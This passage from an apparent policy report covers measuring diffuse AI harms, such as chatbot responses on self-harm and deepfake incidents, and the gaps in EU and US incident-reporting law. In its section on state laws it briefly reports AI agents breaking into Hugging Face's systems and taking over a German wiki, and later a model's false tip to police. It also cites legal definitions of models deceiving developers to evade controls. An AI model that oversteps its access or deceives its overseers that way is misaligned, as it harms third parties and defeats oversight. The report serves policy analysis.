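| As published | 2.4 and 4.0 million | 0.60 and 0.33 | 59% | 32% | 10% |
| A third of 2025 conversations were with other chatbots, which did not improve | 2.4 and 5.1 million | 0.60 and 0.42 | 34% | 54% | 12% |
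| GPT-4o failed 17% of the time | 0.7 and 1.7 million | 0.17 and 0.14 | 13% | 78% | 8% |
| Use grew by 16% and was steady during 2025 | 2.4 and 1.9 million | 0.60 and 0.40 | 12% | 81% | 2% |

The last row uses a survey instead of company figures. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that the share of Americans who had used generative AI in the past week rose from 31 to 36 percent between 2024 and mid-2025, an increase of only 16 percent. In Mengesha and colleagues' figures, relevant conversations tripled. The 16 percent is probably too low, because the surveys counted people, not conversations, and existing users may have started using chatbots more. The 2025 survey also took place before the last five months of the year, when the estimated number of users was highest.

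The published user numbers look too high. They imply that ChatGPT had about 153 million weekly US users in December 2025. Two months later, 44 percent of American adults, or about 117 million people, said they had ever used it, according to Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026). That share was 34 percent in 2025 and 23 percent in 2024. Teenagers and people with several accounts could explain part of the gap. The American share of ChatGPT's users may also have fallen below 18 percent as the product spread abroad.

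The estimate that total harm grew also depends on applying the 0.15 percent share to both years, although OpenAI published that figure only in October 2025. Total harm would have fallen if the 2024 share had been above 0.25 percent. At 0.3 percent, for example, there would have been 8 million relevant conversations that year, 4.8 million of them bad. Dai and colleagues found that Reddit posts about using ChatGPT for therapy became more common, which is some evidence against a higher share in 2024, but people may just have become more willing to write about it.

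Applying ChatGPT's figures to every chatbot requires another assumption, that other chatbots are similar. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) found that 24 percent of adults use Gemini, 14 percent Meta AI and 3 percent Character.ai. Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026. Character.ai has far fewer users than ChatGPT, but it is popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the well-known suicide cases. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the average could hide differences between platforms and age groups, and suggest separate analyses of teenagers and companion chatbots.

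A single failure rate for each model also hides the effect of long conversations. In several well-known cases, the user had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, and OpenAI has said it is working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations. If a few very long conversations cause most of the serious harm, a fall in the average failure rate may be weak evidence that the risk of death has fallen.

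The figures show only that ChatGPT's responses to difficult conversations about self-harm probably improved in the second half of 2025, at least by OpenAI's standards. They don't show how many bad responses Americans received or whether chatbots as a group became safer, so "unclassifiable" would have been a better label for the whole market.

### Six phases borrowed from public health

Governments had to act on incomplete case counts during the COVID-19 pandemic, and many tied their measures to the phase of the epidemic. Abraham and colleagues propose the same approach for AI harms, with six phases:

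1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded an incident.
2. Rare occurrence: incidents are sporadic.
3. Rapid expansion: incidents grow faster than use, without effective controls.
4. Endemic and unmitigated: incidents persist at a high rate.
5. Endemic and mitigated: incidents persist, but are less frequent and less severe.
6. Rare and mitigated: controls keep incidents infrequent and mild.

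A harm can also return to an earlier phase, for example from phase 5 to phase 4 if a safeguard stops working. The phase can guide the response. Occasional monitoring may be enough for a rare harm, while a rapidly expanding one needs immediate investigation.

Software first corrects the incident counts. It raises the counts for recent months, because some incidents take time to reach the database. It also divides the counts by a measure of exposure and uses the number of Google searches on the subject to adjust for media attention. Other programs then check the corrected series for lasting changes and assign provisional phases. Experts are supposed to combine these results with what they know about the technology and make the final decision.

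Abraham and colleagues insist on experts because the software's phases for self-driving cars barely matched those from official collision reports. They also worry about careless announcements. In early 2026, the AI Incident Database wrote on its blog that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* ran a headline saying a "study" had found that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale.

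### Deepfakes before and after 2022

Abraham and colleagues then applied the method to deepfakes, which have no official count. They took 296 incidents from the AI Incident Database between March 2017 and September 2025. They estimated exposure from eight popular open-source programs for swapping faces or cloning voices. The programs' code is on GitHub, where users can "star" a project they like or want to find again. The exposure index adds up these stars, halving each star's weight every 24 months to allow for tools going out of date.

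A statistical model predicted the number of incidents each month from the index, Google searches for "deepfake" and a smooth trend over time. Incidents rose above the prediction in March 2022 and stayed above it for the remaining 43 months, though raw counts were near zero until the end of 2022 and surged only in 2023. Abraham and colleagues conclude that deepfakes passed from a dormant phase to an endemic, unmitigated one, and that the change appeared in raw counts a year late.

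The database shows a long-term increase even without a statistical correction, from about 14 deepfake incidents in the five years before March 2022 to an average of 6.5 a month afterwards. The March 2022 date is much less certain. Other versions of the same analysis put the main break in September 2021, February 2022 or January 2023. If the break came in January 2023, the correction would have given no early warning, because the raw counts surged at the same time. That version also has only about ten incidents in the 15 months before the break, so a few more or fewer could easily move the date.

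The proposed cause of the break also came too late. Abraham and colleagues link March 2022 to the mainstream release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion. Roop's GitHub page dates from 28 May 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. Roop could have contributed to the surge in 2023, but not to a change 14 months earlier.

Even the label depends partly on judgment. The six-phase rules classify the period after March 2022 as endemic and *mitigated*, because the excess was moderate and declining slightly. Abraham and colleagues called it "unmitigated" because they found no evidence that any intervention had produced a lasting reduction. Their choice was reasonable, but a regulator who saw only the software's label might have relaxed.

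### Stars as a measure of exposure

Stars measure how many GitHub users have noticed a program, which is a poor guide to how many fakes people make with it. Roop's star count can include students who have never run it and miss fraudsters who use it every day. The index also leaves out people who clone voices on commercial websites. It doesn't measure how many people receive a fake, which is closer to what matters for fraud and can range from one accountant to a million social media users.

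This can make a growing harm look harmless. If incidents rise from 8 to 12 a month while the index doubles, incidents per unit of exposure fall by a quarter. In the version of the analysis that divides the years into five periods, February to September 2025 had the highest rate of incidents, 13.2 a month, yet it counted as "rare and mitigated" under the rules because the repositories had gained so many stars. Abraham and colleagues say it is an open question whether the risk had really returned to normal or exposure had just grown faster than incidents.

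The adjustment for media attention is also uncertain. A typical rise in Google searches was associated with 88 percent more incidents, but the association was not statistically significant. Searches may also rise because of a shocking incident, in which case adjusting for them removes some of the real harm from the estimate.

Sparse early data are an even bigger problem when Abraham and colleagues test whether policies worked. They report that deepfake risk fell significantly in the three months after TikTok changed its rules in August 2020. The database recorded about 0.3 deepfake incidents a month in that period, so the comparison probably rests on one or two incidents and is very weak evidence that the policy worked.

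Better measures would be the number of fakes made or people targeted, but such figures are scarce. Phone companies might estimate the number of scam calls, and social media companies could publish how many deepfakes they remove per million uploads, though removals would still depend on how hard each company looked.

### When to abstain

Mengesha and colleagues' method needs only four totals, and they estimate that one monitoring question takes an hour or two to evaluate. The method can use company data on harms that never reach the news. But it can't show when within a period a change happened, and it can turn weak figures into a percentage that looks precise. Abraham and colleagues' method needs years of monthly incident data, a monthly measure of exposure and a panel of experts, but it may be able to date a change and check whether it followed a new product or law.

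Only Mengesha and colleagues have a formal rule for abstaining, and they use it to decline to classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, because nobody counts failed attacks and the records of successful ones conflict. In one set of reports, recorded breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year while breaches in the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of these reports didn't give the firm's size.

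They also decline to estimate harm per use for investment scams that use deepfakes. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but only the 2025 report has a section on AI, which lists about 4,400 investment complaints that mention AI. Nobody knows how many people received such a scam and ignored it. Deliberate harms are especially hard to estimate with this method because criminals don't publish their attempts.

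The six-phase model has no equivalent rule. It classifies a month without incidents as "no evidenced occurrence", even if the database's editors were just looking elsewhere. An "insufficient evidence" label would help. Experts should use it when different reasonable settings give different phases, when the result depends on a handful of incidents, or when no measure of exposure tracks actual use. By these standards, they could say that recorded deepfake incidents became much more common after 2022, but not whether deepfake tools became more dangerous per use.

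Analysts also can't use the four-trajectory framework to discover an unknown harm, because they have to name the risk event first, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. The framework becomes useful once somebody has described a first case. After doctors published the case of bromide poisoning, for example, a company could have searched its records for similar advice and divided the number of cases it found by the number of conversations about diet.

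## What the law requires companies to report

Analysts could rely less on guesswork if AI companies had to publish the harms they knew about and the number of people using their products. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that require companies to report some AI incidents. But lawmakers wrote these laws mainly for severe single events, so they mostly don't cover harms that affect one person at a time.

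### Who must report what

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. Article 55 applies to providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". Both articles require providers to report "serious incidents". According to the definition quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to even one person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

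The American laws apply to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, makes them report any "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and this results in death or injury.
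- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- Outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from "a single incident". The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded its developer's or user's control, or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

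New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act adopts California's definition, though an earlier version had a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. The governor signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* that passed the state Senate also requires more than 50 victims in a single incident. Illinois's governor signed the final bill on 6 July, according to a timeline from the software distributor Carahsoft.

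| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public sees | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National authority where the incident happened | No routine publication | August 2026 as enacted, but EU lawmakers have moved to delay the high-risk rules |
| AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office | No routine publication | August 2025 |
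| SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority for the 24-hour reports | Yearly anonymised totals from 2027 | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 if imminent | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly reports from 2028 | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 | 72 hours; 24 if imminent | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Redacted safety audits from 2028 | 1 January 2027 |

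The dates that EU lawmakers favoured in 2026 would delay Article 73 considerably. Most high-risk rules would start in December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products would start in August 2028.

### One harm under each law

In a hypothetical case, an update to a popular assistant makes it recommend the wrong dose of a common medicine, and 300 people across 20 countries follow the advice. Of these, 270 feel ill and recover at home, 28 need hospital treatment and two die. Ten of the countries are in the EU and account for 100 of the cases, including nine hospital patients and one death.

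Article 73 probably wouldn't apply, because answering questions about medicines does not by itself make a general-purpose assistant a high-risk system. It could be high-risk if the company sold it as a medical device for calculating doses. The AI Act would then require the company to report only breaches of fundamental rights, and the EU's medical device rules would govern reports of health injuries.

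Article 73 has one provision that covers conduct in several countries. A provider has two days to report a "widespread infringement", which can mean the same unlawful practice by one company in at least three EU countries. That definition suits scattered harms, but it covers only acts that break EU law protecting individuals, and a wrong answer about a medicine may not break any such law.

Article 55 is the best fit. If the assistant runs on a model with systemic risk, each of the ten serious EU cases meets the definition of a serious incident, and the reports would all go to the AI Office, which could notice that they were alike. The 90 milder EU cases would not count. The company can report only the serious cases it learns about, and a chatbot conversation rarely shows that the user later went to hospital. If the company learned of one serious case in ten, the AI Office would receive a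 single report.

The three state laws would not apply. Only 30 people died or were seriously injured, and the threshold is more than 50. They were also hurt in separate conversations, which may not count as a "single incident". The laws don't define that term, so a regulator might argue that the faulty update was one incident that harmed them all. Even if 3,000 people had died, the laws still would not apply, because bad medical advice is not on the list of conduct that makes a risk catastrophic, and no one lost control of the model.

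A per-event threshold applies to each event separately, however large the total harm. Ten thousand hospital admissions, each after a different conversation, are ten thousand events with one victim each. All of them would still fall below California's threshold if it were lowered from 50 victims to five.

Patients could try to report the harm themselves, since all three states must set up a way for members of the public to report critical safety incidents. California's form must ask for the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. New York and Illinois require the same four items, according to the insurance publisher IRMI and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. But a patient who took the wrong dose could not truthfully give a reason that it qualifies.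 The required items also leave out the model version, which officials would need to connect the cases to the update. California's emergency office must review developers' reports, but it only "may" review those from the public.

The state laws also miss much more conspicuous events. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and California said the break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

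In Europe, OpenAI filed a serious incident report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) argues that the episode did not clearly meet the legal definition, since nobody died and critical infrastructure kept running. Companies may therefore sometimes report more than the law requires, at least when the story is already public. The European Commission confirmed the filing but would not say when it received the report or which article OpenAI filed it under.

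### Reporting a trend

Medical device law has a reporting rule better suited to cases like the 270 people who recovered at home. Article 88 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects. The requirement applies if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk and could expose people to unacceptable risks. Manufacturers compare the number of incidents with the number they had predicted. They must specify the statistical method and observation period in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient test after seeing the data.

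Suppose the assistant's maker normally receives 48 complaints a month about wrong doses, and one in ten of the 300 victims complains. What the company would see depends on timing and on how it sorts complaints:

| How the 30 extra complaints arrive | Expected | Observed | How often chance alone would produce this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one month | 48 | 78 | Less than once in 10,000 months |
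| Spread over a year | 576 | 606 | About one year in nine |
| Spread over a year, counting only the affected medicine | 24 | 54 | Almost never |

A trend rule would easily catch a sudden fault, but it would catch a slow one only if the company counted complaints about each medicine separately. A company that watched hundreds of medicines would need a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms. It would also have to adjust the expected number of complaints for growth in use, and a news story could increase complaints even if there were no new fault. Still, the company would have to report the trend even if nobody had proved that any single complaint was serious or that the assistant had caused it.

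A simpler option is to require periodic summaries. In the EU, the maker of a new drug normally files a safety report every six months for the drug's first two years on the market, once a year for the next two, and every three years after that. The report reviews the drug's benefits and risks and estimates how many people have taken it. Regulators therefore receive this estimate along with the reported cases, even when nothing dramatic has happened.

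AI law includes only parts of either approach. Under the AI Act, a provider that learns its high-risk system presents a risk must investigate and tell the authorities, and a pattern of minor injuries could reveal such a risk. But the Act sets no test for an increase in these injuries, and general-purpose assistants mostly fall outside the duty.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI signed in 2025, goes a little further. According to Hennis, companies must reassess their safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that systemic risks are no longer acceptable, and the same evidence is grounds for updating the model's safety report. The code also lists public forums and social media among the places a company may monitor. A cluster of wrong doses might lead to an updated report, but only if the company considered it evidence of a systemic risk.

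SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to report to California every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. These reports summarize any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developers' internal use of their own models. The state could ask for a summary of harm to users on the same schedule.

California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, comes closest to requiring a count. From July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, and the office must publish the data. Operators must also describe how they detect and respond to users' suicidal thoughts. The figures will be useful, but operators don't have to report how many users they have, so a rise in referrals could just reflect a growing user base. The yearly reports cover only suicide-related matters, so they would not reveal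 the wrong doses.

### What listed companies tell investors

Companies listed on American stock exchanges have a separate duty to disclose information that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) investigated whether companies disclose AI incidents to investors this way. They took 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database and matched 307 to 21 listed American companies. For each matched incident, they searched the annual, quarterly and current reports that the company filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in the following 12 months.

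| Most specific disclosure within 12 months | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Even the general language matched both the technology and the type of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. In the rest, it matched only one. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk in annual filings rose from 4 percent in 2020 to over 43 percent in 2024, so investors can read a lot about harms AI might cause but very little about harms it has caused.

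The search seems to have been thorough. Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents for which the search had found no specific disclosure, and they found none either. With a sample of 40, the true miss rate could still be as high as 7 percent, but even then, about nine in ten incidents would have no specific disclosure.

Whether a company discloses an incident seems to depend more on money than on how many people were hurt. The few specific disclosures mostly concerned formal legal trouble or large losses, such as about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business. Two of the 42 most severe incidents had a specific or legal disclosure, compared with four of the 215 least severe. Those numbers are too small to show whether severity affects disclosure.

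These findings don't show that the companies broke the law. Alphabet and Meta account for 167 of the 307 incidents, and an error that injured 300 people might cost either company too little to matter to investors. The sample includes only incidents that reached the news, so it omits diffuse harms that nobody reported. It also omits 243 incidents that involved private companies.

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC specify which AI incidents are important enough to disclose. One example is an error that requires "widespread customer remediation". Because this test considers a fault's combined effect across customers, it could cover the wrong doses if the company had to contact everyone who had received the advice, but a company that fixed the model without telling customers would have nothing to disclose.

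### Proposals for wider reporting

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which preceded SB 53, recommended combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also calls for a hybrid system that includes compulsory reporting, with reports going to an independent body. SB 53 provides for both kinds of report, but its narrow definition of an incident applies to both. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting such laws into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

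*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research organisation GovAI, makes seven recommendations. It calls for companies to report near misses as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use, and for independent investigations of the most serious cases. It also recommends better ways to trace an AI agent to whoever runs it, rules on which data companies must keep, legal protection for early reports, and checks that companies have fixed the problem and shared the lessons.

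Those changes mainly address agents that escape their controls, and none of the seven would require companies to report trends. Near-miss reporting could still help with the wrong doses if it covered ordinary errors. A pharmacist who catches a wrong dose before the patient takes it has seen the same fault as a doctor who treats a poisoning, and pharmacists would probably see it more often. But the pharmacist's case would not count if a near miss means an event that almost became a catastrophe.

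Federal guidance from October 2026 has the same focus. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes voluntary practices that three agencies published for "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that undermine its operator's safeguards. This definition does not cover an assistant that answers a question wrongly.

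In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a paper from Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, Matias and Zhang (2026) criticise New York's law for relying on the computing power used to train a model. They would instead judge risk by a system's autonomy, its access to tools and the setting in which people use it. They also want reports from the whole supply chain, because the developer of an open-weight model can't see what happens after others download it. This would suit diffuse harms better, because a clinic that uses an AI assistant may know that a patient became ill, while the supplier knows which version gave the advice.

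### Objections and replies

Reporting costs money, which is hardest on small companies. Existing American laws largely avoid this problem by covering only developers of very large models. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* also requires large developers to pay for the office that oversees them. Extending the reporting duty to every clinic and app maker would be much more expensive, which is why Matias and Zhang want to build infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper. A company that already counts complaints could probably produce a quarterly summary at little extra cost, but one that has never looked for harm would have to start monitoring for it.

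A flood of trivial reports is a more serious worry. If an assistant had a billion weekly users and gave one in a million of them bad medical advice each week, individual reporting would produce 1,000 reports a week about that fault alone. Regulators can raise the reporting threshold when this happens, as US road-safety officials did in 2025 for minor crashes of self-driving cars, but a higher threshold removes the small cases that reveal a diffuse harm. A better rule would let companies report minor cases as totals, broken down by model version and type of harm, and require individual reports only for deaths and serious injuries.

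The hardest objection to answer is that companies will be less candid if their reports can be used against them. Hoefer points out that an honest account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, would also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. The EU's code of practice states that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but that alone would not stop a court from considering the report's contents. GovAI proposes trials of "safe harbours", which protect companies that report early. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* had earlier suggested protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme.

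If the protection only stopped plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence, an injured patient could still sue over the wrong dose and obtain the conversation through the court. Protecting the company from liability for the harm would give the regulator information but leave injured patients unable to recover damages from the company. The narrower protection seems fair, though it might not reassure a company's lawyers enough.

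Legal risk also discourages companies from looking for harm. SB 53's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident. Hoefer describes a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Anthropic could have met a 15-day limit that began on discovery, despite the delay of more than two months. Requiring companies to search for specified harms at regular intervals would address late discovery better than a shorter deadline.

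Companies and governments also have reasons to keep reports confidential. California exempts incident reports from its public records law because its legislature reasoned that publishing them could endanger people or make an incident harder to deal with. That makes sense for a report that explains how to steal a model, but it is a weak reason to withhold the number of complaints about a medicine. Publishing that number would endanger nobody and could prompt a doctor with one puzzling patient to report the case. California's yearly totals could provide such figures, but they will cover only critical safety incidents, so they would leave out the 300 people who received the wrong dose.
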